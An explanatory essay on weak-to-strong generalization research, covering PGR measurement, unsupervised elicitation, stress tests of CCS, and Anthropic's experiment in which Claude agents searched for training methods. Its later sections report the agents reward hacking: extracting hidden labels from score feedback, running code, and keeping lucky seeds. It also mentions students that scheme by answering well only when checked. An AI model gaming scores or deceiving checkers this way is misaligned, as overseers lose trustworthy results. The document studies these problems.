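Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities models assign to their answers.

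Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students gained more from training when they were initially less similar to their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models, so much of the raw correlation reflects their difference in ability. Goel and colleagues think the remainder comes from complementary knowledge. On questions that the ceiling model got wrong and the supervisor got right, the trained student was right 42.2% of the time, so the supervisor was teaching it something new as well as bringing out what it already knew.

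PGR's usual ceiling leaves out what the supervisor's knowledge could add. On average, the supervisors scored 4.1 percentage points above the untrained student, the trained students 7.4 and the ceiling 11.2. Goel and colleagues estimate that a student combining the ceiling's knowledge with the supervisor's could score 14.1 points above the untrained student. Based on these averages, the trained students recovered 46% of the gap between the supervisors and the usual ceiling, and 33% of the gap between the supervisors and the higher one.

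The choice of models may bias PGR downwards. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more mistakes if they come from the same developer or have the same architecture. Anthropic's automated researchers worked with two Qwen models, which probably share more mistakes with each other than a person would share with a superhuman AI. If so, a superhuman AI might learn more from a human supervisor than the stronger Qwen model learned from the weaker one. Imitation saliency has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

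### Doing without the supervisor

If the student already has a good grasp of the task, it may not need the supervisor's labels at all. Unsupervised elicitation means bringing out a model's abilities without any labels from outside. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, trained models on labels the models had produced themselves. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels with a high score:

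score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability measures how confidently the model can predict each label from all the others, and α sets its weight in the score. Labels contradict each other when, for example, two different answers to the same sum are both marked correct. The search typically starts with eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label the model predicts, repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck.

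This method reached 77.0% on judging solutions to school mathematics problems, compared with 78.1% for training on correct labels, and 90.9% compared with 92.0% on telling true claims from common misconceptions. It reached 68.0% on choosing the better of two chat replies, higher than the 65.5% for training on labels from human annotators.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues also tried a task at which models clearly outperform people, deciding which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time. The algorithm, which didn't use the annotators' labels, reached 79.7%, almost the same as the 80.5% that correct labels gave. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels did worse than either. This is a small-scale case of real people supervising a model that is better than them at the task. But there were only 48 human-labelled examples, and their labels were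 53.8% accurate, barely better than guessing, so the comparison provides little evidence about more careful human supervision.

The algorithm failed when the model had no way to infer the task. In one test, the experimenters paired poems so that the better one was always the one that mentioned the sun. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and the algorithm did no better than chance, because mentioning the sun is unrelated to the general concept of good poetry that a model has learned. People may have many preferences like this. Standard datasets mostly test concepts that models have already learned well, such as correctness, so results on them will tend to make methods that ignore the supervisor look better than they are.

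Leakage may also have helped here. Wen, Ankner and colleagues could not check whether the pretraining text of their Llama models included the test questions. They point out that a similar method also worked for a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, whose pretraining text certainly did not include the experiment's training data. That assistant did as well on average as one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code, but another Claude model did the scoring.

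### Removing three conveniences

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure how these experiments differ from the real problem. It identifies three convenient properties of standard test sets: truth is the most salient feature, right and wrong examples are equally common, and every question has an answer that the model can give. It then builds datasets without these properties and tests a range of unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods on them.

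One of these was contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from 2022. It turns each question into two prompts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and records the model's activations on both. It subtracts the average activation for each ending, so that the final word does not give the answer away. It then trains a probe, a simple linear classifier, that assigns each prompt a probability of being true. The probe minimises

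(p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second is small when at least one is near 0, which penalizes answering 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

This formula doesn't refer to truth, so CCS can find any feature that consistently separates "Yes" from "No", such as whether somebody mentioned in the prompt agrees. CCS also doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true". Canavan and colleagues chose the end that agreed better with the correct answers, which nobody could do for superhuman work.

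**Methods can pick up features other than truth.** Canavan and colleagues tested methods on picking the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. When they added a remark that a professor favoured one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution made a difference of less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense made a difference of less than 2. They also tested whether methods could label political statements as factually correct or incorrect. The labels from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness.

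**One label is rare.** Someone checking an AI's code for sabotage will mostly see harmless code. Canavan and colleagues tested methods on sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. They measured AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one, where 0.5 is chance. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, the only method to exceed 0.75 was a probe trained on an easy task with known answers (whether one number is larger than another), which reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the same probe reached only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 if the training data were balanced. A researcher who tested only the smaller model with balanced training data would have preferred CCS.

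Imbalance did not always hurt. On mathematics, CCS worked as well as usual or better when every training solution was wrong, which surprised the experimenters, but it did significantly worse when every solution was right.

**Some questions have no answer.** Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. An ideal method would give extreme scores to right and wrong solutions and middling scores to all the opinions. They measured this by the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics, with both kinds of text weighted equally. That share would approach 100% for an ideal method and be 50% for one that scored both kinds alike. Every method stayed below 60%. Some of them had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, so testing those on mathematics alone would not have revealed the problem.

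It would help to be able to predict which questions a model will get wrong. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trained a classifier on one set of science questions to predict whether the strong model can answer a question correctly, and the classifier worked to some extent on other subjects and harder questions. But those questions all had right answers, unlike the political opinions.

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to combine 128 or 256 different probes (ensembling), in the hope that some track truth even if the most salient feature is something else. The second was to train a single probe on both the CCS formula and the easy labelled task. When the target was factual correctness, every method except certain ensembles mainly tracked political leaning. Neither remedy worked reliably across the three challenges, even when the two were combined.

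They did not test fine-tuning or any weak-to-strong method, so their figures do not carry over directly to PGR, but the confidence loss has a similar weakness. It rounds half the student's answers to "yes", so on code that is 99% safe it would push the student towards calling half of it malicious. Burns and colleagues suggest estimating the right share from the supervisor's labels instead. When one label was much more common than the other, they also had poor results with related methods that reward confident answers.

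### Longer answers, wider gaps and students with aims

In nearly all these experiments, the model chooses between given answers, whereas people will want a superhuman AI to write code, plans and research. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) comes closer to that use by training seven- or eight-billion-parameter models on replies written by three-billion-parameter models. Its method improves the small model's replies by favouring words that became more likely after that model was trained on preferences. The paper reports an average gain of about 16.5% over the larger model's starting point.

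Using written replies makes the task more realistic but the score less reliable, because written replies have no answer key and the benchmarks for them rely on an AI judge. Goel and colleagues found that such judges favour models that resemble them. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

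The gap in ability is another simplification. In recent experiments the student usually has less than ten times as many parameters as its supervisor. Burns and colleagues covered a much wider range and found that as students grew, PGR rose on language tasks but fell on chess. Training through a chain of increasingly large models helped in chess, but only a little on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. *Trust Functions* (2026), which trains students only on labels that a separate predictor rates as trustworthy, also found that chains beat direct training as students grow. So the best method for a narrow gap may not be the best for a wide one, and no single trend shows what would happen with a superhuman AI.

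Two more differences would not show up in a score. One is that a real model might scheme. The plan Burns and colleagues describe assumes that a freshly pretrained model may be highly intelligent but has no long-term goals. If that is wrong, a student could give excellent answers whenever it expected someone to check, and PGR would be just as high. Canavan and colleagues also leave out AI systems that deliberately interfere with the methods.

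The other difference is that the experimenters know the answers, so they can see when a method has failed. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a method for catching AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If it failed, people might not find out until something went badly wrong.

### What each difference threatens

The table groups the differences by whether they mainly distort how high the scores are, how the methods rank, or neither visibly. There is less evidence on rankings than on score levels, and much of the evidence on rankings concerns methods other than weak-to-strong training.

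| Disanalogy | What it threatens | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Students are poor at imitating their supervisors | Level (too high), and probably ranking | PGR fell almost to 0 when imitation became trivial, and the confidence loss lost most of its lead |
| Pretraining text contains similar tasks | Level (too high), and possibly ranking | Vision models recovered about half the gap without leakage; the advantage to prompting is a conjecture |
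| A small model makes the mistakes, not a person | Level, in an unknown direction | Equally accurate labels gave very different PGRs, depending on where the mistakes fell |
| Truth is the most salient feature | Level (too high) and ranking | Most methods lost over 10 points to a professor's opinion, and methods without labels failed on the poems |
| Right and wrong examples are equally common | Ranking | CCS did well on balanced data, but an easy-to-hard probe did best when malicious code was rare |
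| The gap in ability is narrow | Ranking | The confidence loss helped large students and slightly harmed small ones |
| Tasks are yes-or-no questions | Ranking | Some methods, such as rounding half the answers to "yes", do not apply to written work |
| Every question has an answer | Neither visibly | Methods were accurate on mathematics and just as confident about political opinions |
| The experimenters know the answers | Neither visibly | Failures that show up in a testbed could go unnoticed in use |
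| The student has no aims | Neither visibly | A deceptive student could score as well as an honest one |

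## How did AI agents raise the weak-to-strong score from 0.23 to 0.97?

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which nine AI agents spent five days looking for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. The agents reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers on the same testbed. Wen and colleagues, who ran the experiment, chose the models, data and score in advance, and the agents could change only the method.

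### The fixed parts

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base. Wen and colleagues wanted a large gap in ability between the two, short training runs, and a supervisor that did better than guessing, since the student could learn nothing from labels that were no better than random.

The three testbeds covered chat preference, mathematics and code. Each had one training set for the supervisor, another for the student, and two test sets, one similar to the training data and one deliberately different.

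| Testbed | Training and similar test questions | Different test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, collections of rated chat replies | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, benchmarks for reward models |
| Mathematics | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US school competition |
| Code | Easy to medium problems from TACO, a programming collection | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

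Wen and colleagues worked hard to prevent shortcuts. They made sure that a model could not answer by recalling its pretraining text. In the code testbed, half the solutions at each level of difficulty were correct, so a model could not do well by guessing that solutions to hard problems were wrong. The solutions also came from many language models, which made it harder to judge a solution by its style. The agents still found shortcuts in mathematics and code, so Wen and colleagues used only chat preference for hill-climbing and kept mathematics and code for later tests.

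The agents never had the correct labels for either the training or the test questions. They could send predictions to a remote server as often as they liked, and it returned a PGR each time. A limit on submissions would have stopped them from gaming the score only if it had been very strict, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, they planned their submissions more carefully.

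The agents could score their methods on the test questions an unlimited number of times, and they used the scores to decide which methods to keep. No model trained on the questions, but this use meant they were not strictly a held-out test. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was in effect a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods.

### Nine agents against two researchers

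To set the human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods:

- training the student on all of the supervisor's labels;
- training it only on the labels the supervisor was confident about;
- unsupervised elicitation, here starting from the strong model's own answers before any training;
- critic training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach the strong model to write critiques that help the weak one judge.

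The best result was a PGR of 0.23. The researchers also tried just giving the strong model a prompt that Anthropic had optimised for its own pretrained models.

The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each working in its own sandbox (an isolated space for running code), and they shared a forum. They started with working code for the researchers' baselines and for common jobs such as training a model. Nobody told them what order to do things in. They reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work. Computing and running Claude cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

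The people tuned four existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and build on the people's code, so the two scores don't compare people and agents at the same task. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. The 0.23 is better understood as the starting point of the agents' search than as the limit of what people could do. A later study by Chen and colleagues collected 30 new ideas from 28 safety researchers, and the agents' best methods beat them all. But those researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison. No human team in either study ran the same search with the same computing power and unlimited scoring.

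The agents' score is also the best of many attempts, which biases it upwards. Suppose a method's true PGR is 0.60 and random variation in training gives the measured values a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 100 runs would typically score about 0.72, even with no improvement in the method. Variation of that size could easily explain the difference between a method at 0.93 and one at 0.97, but not a rise from 0.23 to 0.97.

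The comparison shows that agents can make large gains on a scored testbed quickly and cheaply, with little human help. Anthropic is cautious about generalising from this, calling the problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it had a single objective measure to optimise.

### A method built on consistency

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93, but not the one that reached 0.97. The 0.93 method combines contrast-consistent search (CCS), which finds a truth-like feature in a model's activations without labels, with an evolution strategy, a kind of random search.

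It relies on the fact that the order of two replies should not matter. If reply A is better than reply B, it is still better when B comes first. A model with a poor grasp of the task may break this rule, for instance by favouring whichever reply it reads first. Checking for such contradictions requires no labels. The method works as follows:

1. It shows the strong model every pair of replies in both orders and trains a CCS probe on the activations at each layer, keeping the layer where the probe's loss is lowest. The two orders take the place of the "Yes" and "No" prompts in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), which introduced CCS.
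2. To decide which end of the probe's scale means "better", it picks the end that agrees with the supervisor on most examples.
3. It gives each training example a weight. If the probe and the supervisor agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the weight is the lower confidence multiplied by a small number.
4. It draws a new training set according to these weights and trains the strong model on it for one pass, in the ordinary way, using the supervisor's labels.
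5. It refines the trained model with the evolution strategy.
6. It does all this with 16 different random seeds and combines the 16 models' answers.

Suppose the probe is 90% confident and the supervisor 70%. If they agree, the example gets a weight of 0.9. If they disagree and the small number is 0.1, it gets 0.07, so it will rarely appear in the new training set.

Ordinary training calculates how to adjust each of a model's weights to reduce its error. An evolution strategy, as *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) explains, does without that calculation. It makes random changes to the weights, scores the altered models, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. The agents' version tries each random change δ in both directions, adding it and subtracting it, and then updates the weights θ:

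θ ← θ + α × (fitness₊ − fitness₋) / 2σ × δ

Here fitness₊ is the score with δ added to the weights, and fitness₋ is the score with δ subtracted. σ is the typical size of the random changes, and α sets how far to move. The weights move in the direction of δ if adding it gives the better score, and in the opposite direction otherwise. To keep this manageable, the method changes only a small set of weights added to the model for fine-tuning.

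The fitness comes from 200 randomly chosen training examples, without their labels. Let p₁ be the probability the model gives to A being better when A comes first, and p₂ the probability it gives to B being better when B comes first. The fitness is then the average of

(1 − |p₁ − (1 − p₂)|) × |2p₁ − 1|

The first factor is 1 when the two answers are consistent and falls as they diverge. The second is 0 for a probability of 50% and approaches 1 as the probability nears 0% or 100%. A model that gives A a probability of 80% when A comes first, and B a probability of 30% when B comes first, scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A model that gives 95% to whichever reply comes first is confident but inconsistent, and scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

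But neither factor depends on which reply is better. A model that gives the better reply 95% in both orders scores 0.9, and so does a model that gives it 5% in both orders. A model that always prefers the longer reply can score just as well. The refinement can make the student's judgements steadier and more decisive, but which reply the student favours has to come from the earlier steps, where the supervisor's labels orient the probe, help set the weights and serve as the training target. This was evidently enough on the chat data, since the server calculated PGR from the correct labels. It might not be enough where another feature, such as the professor's opinion in Canavan and colleagues' tests, is more salient than the right answer.

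Some of the 0.93 may have little to do with weak supervision. At test time, each of the 16 models judges every pair in both orders and averages the two results. The method then discards the highest 15% and lowest 15% of the models' answers and averages the rest. Combining models this way would probably also help models trained on correct labels. The agents' testbed had a fixed ceiling, so any such general benefit counts as recovered gap.

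### A method that models the supervisor's mistakes

Another of the agents' methods reached a PGR of 0.78 by estimating the probability that each of the supervisor's labels is wrong. This is a form of noise modelling, which Burns and colleagues had already listed among the standard techniques for learning from unreliable labels. The agents' version lets the estimated error rate vary from question to question, as a weak model's actual error rate does.

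Before any training, the method prompts the strong model to choose the better of two replies, using several wordings of the prompt and showing the replies in both orders. Three wordings would give six scores, each the difference between the log-probabilities of answering "A" and "B". Together these scores form a prior, an estimate of which reply is better before taking the supervisor's label into account.

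The method then describes each question by four signals:

- how confident the supervisor is;
- which way the strong model leans on average, and how strongly;
- how much its opinion varies with the wording and order;
- whether it agrees with the supervisor.

From these signals it estimates two rates for each question: how often the supervisor would choose A if A were better, and how often it would choose A if B were better. There are no correct labels to estimate these rates from. Instead, the method looks for the values that make the supervisor's actual labels most probable, given the strong model's prior. Bayes' rule then combines the two sources:

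P(A is better | label) ∝ P(label | A is better) × prior(A is better)

Suppose the prior gives A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor chose B. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time on questions like this, whichever reply is better, the chance that A is better falls to 0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9), or about 21%. If the supervisor is right only 60% of the time, the chance falls only to about 61%, so the method still picks A. If the supervisor is guessing, the chance stays at 70%.

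The student trains on these revised probabilities instead of the original labels. Its predictions should now be better than the untrained model's, so the method uses them to re-estimate the supervisor's error rates, revises the labels and repeats the training. It does two such rounds. The method is called EM posterior because statisticians call this kind of alternation expectation-maximisation, or EM.

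The method's weakness is that it estimates the supervisor's reliability only by comparing the supervisor with the strong model's predictions. If both models make the same mistake, their agreement will count as evidence that the label is right. This is a real possibility with two models from the same developer. The method could work better with a human supervisor whose mistakes overlapped less with the strong model's. It would work worse if the strong model's predictions before training weren't useful.

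### How new were the ideas?

All five methods address the problem of how much to rely on each of the supervisor's labels, but they use different evidence.

| Method | PGR | Signals from the supervisor | Signals from the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | 0.93 | Labels and confidence | Activations, and consistency between the two orders |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | Labels and confidence | Its opinions before training, and later the student's predictions |
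| Overlap density | 0.75 | Labels and confidence | Whether its activations predict a label, and whether similar examples have the same label |
| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | Labels and confidence | None beyond ordinary training |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Labels | How much its error on an example falls during training, and its predictions for examples left out of training |

Wen and colleagues report that the agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. The researchers found most of the ideas simple and intuitive, and understanding a method took them far less time than inventing it would have. They found a few "alien" and give overlap density as an example. But Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) had already proposed a quantity of that name for the same problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*. They argued that weak-to-strong generalization depends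 on how many training examples contain both an easy pattern, which the weak model can learn, and a hard one, which only a stronger model can. The agents' recipe instead scores each example on four signals, including how typical the example is and whether the supervisor was moderately uncertain about it, and trains on the top half. The recipe may be new, but its name and its aim of finding the most useful examples had appeared before.

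The MDL curriculum scored surprisingly well for such a simple method. (MDL stands for minimum description length, the principle of preferring explanations that compress the data well.) It trains the student for two passes over the half of the data on which the supervisor is most confident, then three passes over all of it, with smaller adjustments. This is close to one of the four baselines, training on confident labels only, yet its PGR was about three times the researchers' best. The second phase may account for the difference, but seven days may also have been too little time to tune four methods, or the agents may have benefited from picking the best of many runs. Rerunning both methods with new random seeds and equal tuning would help distinguish these explanations.

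Long searches could also produce methods that combine many small tricks, each fitted to one dataset. Wen and colleagues tracked this by counting lines of code and pseudocode and having Claude rate each method's complexity. Complexity rose with PGR early on, then levelled off while PGR kept rising. The agents often removed parts of their methods to see which ones mattered, and this probably kept complexity down. But even a short method can be fitted to one dataset if it depends on a regularity found only there.

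### What made the search work

Wen and colleagues ran the search with two teams of nine agents. They gave each agent in one team a different starting direction, such as using interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internals) or changing how much each training example counts. These directions were deliberately short and vague. One that Clark quotes in *Import AI 454*, an AI research newsletter, was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation. The agents in the other team chose their own starting points.

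The team with directions improved faster and finished with a higher score. The team without directions still reached almost three times the human baseline, or a little below 0.69. But its agents soon converged on a few ideas, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

To measure this, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and calculated the entropy of the mix at each point in the search:

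H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. If all nine agents were on self-training, H would be 0 bits. With six on self-training and three on one other family it would be about 0.9 bits, and with nine different families about 3.2. Entropy collapsed in the team without directions and stayed higher in the other.

However, there was only one team of each kind, and the agents in a team read one another's findings, so a single early success could pull several of them the same way. The results of nine such agents are therefore not independent. The effect might also be specific to this problem. Across the ten alignment failures that Chen and colleagues studied, how widely the agents explored did not correlate with how well they did. On one of these failures, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), 98% of the methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic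 answers, and scores kept rising. Giving five agents five different ideas from human researchers did not help either.

The two studies may not conflict. Chen and colleagues used a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, and a shared survey of the literature, which could have pointed the agents to good methods from the start. Their human directions were also detailed ideas that each agent had to implement first, whereas the April directions were only hints. There may be little to gain from exploring widely when a standard approach already works, but in April the standard approaches had reached only 0.23.

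More detailed guidance made the April agents perform worse. In one version, Wen and colleagues prescribed a workflow: propose ideas, plan, write code, run a quick check, train in full, analyse the results and repeat. Agents did worse with this workflow than with none. Many ideas rest on an assumption that may be false, such as that the supervisor's confident labels are usually right. Agents left to themselves would test the assumption with a small experiment first, while those following the workflow rushed into a full training run.

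Giving the agents ready-made ideas worked much worse than giving them vague directions. Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, but the pool was heavily skewed towards a few approaches, again including self-training. Many of the ideas sounded principled but failed in practice, and the agents kept spending computing time on them when they would otherwise have changed course after the first bad results.

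For similar reasons, Wen and colleagues prefer to let the agents decide what to try next instead of using an evolutionary algorithm that keeps and varies the highest-scoring ideas. Such an algorithm selects ideas by PGR alone, so it may discard a good idea if training fails because of one badly chosen setting. An agent can read the logs, correct the setting and try again.

Copying everyone's findings into each agent's sandbox also worked better than offering a searchable database, because agents came across results they would not have known to look for. Chen and colleagues later found some evidence that sharing helps. In their sycophancy task, removing the forum lowered the score from 23.3% to 17.1% of the possible improvement, though they ran each condition only once. The April findings on workflows, ready-made ideas and sharing are also tentative, because they come from development runs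 that Wen and colleagues did not repeat at full scale.

Anthropic suggests that running many experiments might make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying. The agents in this study could get by with poor taste because a training run took less than two hours and the server returned a score immediately. If each test took weeks, or people disagreed about what the result meant, an agent with poor taste would get through very few ideas.

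### What the agents could not change

People chose the testbed's models, data and score, which Clark overlooks in writing that proposing research directions was their only meaningful role in this research. Bowkis and colleagues cite the study as an example of the current division of labour, in which people create the measure and agents optimise it. They expect agents eventually to create measures as well, and warn that any flaw in such a measure would spread to all the research that optimises against it. A flaw in a measure created by people would spread in the same way.

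The agents could reweight the data, rewrite labels, invent training objectives, inspect the student's internals and combine as many copies of it as they liked. But they could not replace the supervisor with one whose mistakes were more like a person's, add questions where the student's own predictions were no help, or switch to a score that penalised confident errors.

The choice of models had already affected which ideas worked. Approaches that used reinforcement learning or put worked examples in the student's prompt mostly failed. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the limited abilities of small models and think these approaches might work on more capable ones. A researcher who suspected this could try a larger student, but the agents could only move on to ideas that worked with a four-billion-parameter model.

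## Did the agents' methods work outside the testbed?

After the search, Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and code. Both methods worked on mathematics and one worked on code. The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic production model, and found no measurable gain.

### New questions for the same task

The nearest test was part of the chat score, which included replies from two collections that the students had not trained on. A student that had learned only the habits of the raters behind its training data would probably have scored badly on those replies. But because the agents used this score to choose their methods, the 0.97 doesn't show how well the methods would do on chat data that wasn't used to choose them.

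A high performance gap recovered (PGR) on unfamiliar questions doesn't guarantee high accuracy on them either. The strong ceiling may also do worse on unfamiliar questions, and PGR only compares the student with that ceiling. Le and colleagues separate the two kinds of loss. They take a student trained on one dataset (the source), test it on another (the target), and split its shortfall into two parts:

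shortfall = (target-trained ceiling − source-trained ceiling) + (source-trained ceiling − student)

If a ceiling model trained on correct labels from the target dataset scores 80% on that dataset, one trained on correct labels from the source dataset scores 75%, and the student scores 73%, the student falls 7 points short of the target-trained ceiling. Five of those points come from training on the source dataset instead of the target dataset, and 2 come from the weak labels. In Le and colleagues' tests, which used methods designed by people, the loss from training on the source dataset averaged 5.22 points. A PGR based on the source-trained ceiling leaves out that loss.

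### From chat to mathematics and code

Wen and colleagues applied the same method to mathematics and code, training a new student for each task on a weak supervisor's labels for that task. They could adjust settings, such as how fast the student learns, but could not add or remove any part of the method.

Anthropic reports that the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. A second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but "made matters worse" on code, which presumably means the student performed worse than its weak supervisor and had a negative PGR.

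The agents' 0.47 on code is still about double the best human-tuned method's score. But their lead over the human baseline was only about 0.24 on code, roughly a third of their 0.74 lead on chat. Most ordinary methods scored around 0.2 on all three tasks, so code was not obviously a harder testbed for them. Some of the agents' chat score therefore probably came from features of the chat data or from the long search on it. The better of the two methods on chat was still the better one on both new tasks.

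Wen and colleagues attribute the second method's failure to its heavy reliance on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much less useful on code than on mathematics. This description fits EM posterior, the method that uses those predictions to estimate which of the supervisor's labels are wrong. However, Anthropic calls the second method the agents' second best, and EM posterior's PGR of 0.78 on chat was below another published method's 0.93. Wen and colleagues describe the two methods only as "representative", so it isn't certain which one failed.

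Two methods are too few to estimate what share of the agents' ideas would work outside the testbed. The three tasks were also more alike than their names suggest, since each had two possible answers, and correct and incorrect solutions were equally common in the code data. Adjusting the settings may also have improved the results. If the researchers chose settings by checking results against correct answers, they used information that nobody supervising a superhuman AI would have.

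### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The test least like the testbed used a different model, a different set of chat preferences and Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration Wen and colleagues found improved the result on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Accounts differ on which method this was. Anthropic's announcement calls it the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* accordingly reports that the winning method failed. Wen and colleagues' more specific technical account identifies it as EM posterior and calls it one of the top-performing ideas. If the technical account is right, the method that reached 0.97 has no published result on a production model.

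EM posterior may have been more practical than the 0.93 method. Once trained, its student judges a pair of replies in a single pass. The 0.93 method combines 16 models and shows each one the pair in both orders, so it needs 32 passes. The agents' score did not penalise this extra computation, but Wen and colleagues note that efficiency and compatibility with existing infrastructure matter in production.

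EM posterior corrects the supervisor's labels using the untrained strong model's preferences. The immediate cause of its failure was that these preferences were too weak on the production data. Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time on some kind of question, whichever reply is better, and it picks reply B over reply A. If the strong model gives A a 90% chance of being better, Bayes' rule revises this to about 79%, and the method overturns the label. If the strong model gives A only 55%, the revised chance is about 34% and the label stands. The method overturns a label only when the strong model's confidence in the other answer exceeds the supervisor's estimated reliability. A model with weak preferences is rarely that confident, so the student trains on nearly the same labels as before.

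Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge. They only asked it to answer with a single token, "A" or "B", and did not have it reason first or compare the probabilities it assigned to the text of each reply. Either method might have produced stronger preferences.

Another explanation is that the method depended on the testbed. The small Qwen student happened to have useful preferences about the HelpSteer replies when asked in this simple way, and the agents built a method around those preferences. Wen and colleagues acknowledge more generally that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structures specific to their data and models. A repeat with better questioning could show whether the method can work on Sonnet 4 at all, but even if it succeeded, people would have had to rebuild the part that supplied the method's main evidence. The production labels may also have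 contained fewer mistakes than a half-billion-parameter model's labels, which would leave less to correct.

Nobody has reported rerunning the agents' search on Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues think ideas found on small models may do worse on large ones than ideas the agents would find there directly. The trial therefore tested one product of the search, and the agents might still find good methods for a production model. However, Chen and colleagues found that their agents' methods for other alignment failures still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

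EM posterior's failure on Sonnet 4 was fairly safe, because researchers can detect that a model's preferences are weak without knowing the right answers. A confident but wrong model is more dangerous, since the method would replace good labels with bad ones and nothing in its own calculations would reveal the mistake. If the second method in the code test worked similarly, it could have made results worse in this way.

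### Raising the score without the supervisor

The agents also engaged in reward hacking, raising their scores by methods that bypassed what the scores were meant to measure and had little to do with weak supervision. Each method relied on a property of the testbed.

| Property | What the agents did | Would it exist in superhuman supervision? |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer to a mathematics problem is usually correct | Had the strong model choose that answer, without using the supervisor | Perhaps, on problems where the AI's mistakes vary |
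| Some of the language models that wrote the code were right more often than others | Grouped the solutions by likely author | Probably not, if one AI does all the work |
| Code can be run | Tested the solutions to see which ones worked | Yes, for anything a test can check |
| Results vary with the random seed used in training | Kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next ones | Not without a score to show which run was lucky |
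| Each score gives away something about the hidden labels | Recovered some of the labels | No, because nobody has the labels |

Some of these would be good practice elsewhere, such as running code to see whether it works. In this experiment, running the code counts as cheating because the code questions stand in for work that no available test can check, and a method that runs the code would not help with such work.

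None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and when they patched the testbed, the agents found new ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them, but some hacks are easier to identify than others. Code that runs the solutions it should be judging clearly breaks the rules. Machine learning researchers routinely try several random seeds, however, and there is no sharp line between that and choosing the luckiest one. Chen and colleagues met the same problem in their later study, where 26 of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating were reruns of an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. The April chat scores may therefore still partly reflect luck. This is less of a concern for the mathematics and code results, because the agents had developed those methods on chat.

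The second test sets were designed to differ from the training data, but they did not expose the shortcuts in mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues found that methods exploiting patterns in the data did well on these sets too.

The likely reason is that the second sets changed the questions but kept the patterns the shortcuts relied on. Language models' correct answers to a competition problem still tend to agree, while their wrong answers can differ in many ways. A model that writes better code than others on medium problems may well do so on hard ones too. A test on different data exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there, and the researchers could not ensure this for shortcuts they had not thought of.

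### Which parts depend on the testbed?

Even the agents' legitimate methods may depend on convenient features of the testbed. Canavan and colleagues removed three such features in their stress tests: truth as the most salient feature, equally common labels, and an answer to every question. Nobody has published results for the agents' methods on these datasets, so the weaknesses described below are inferences from the published pseudocode.

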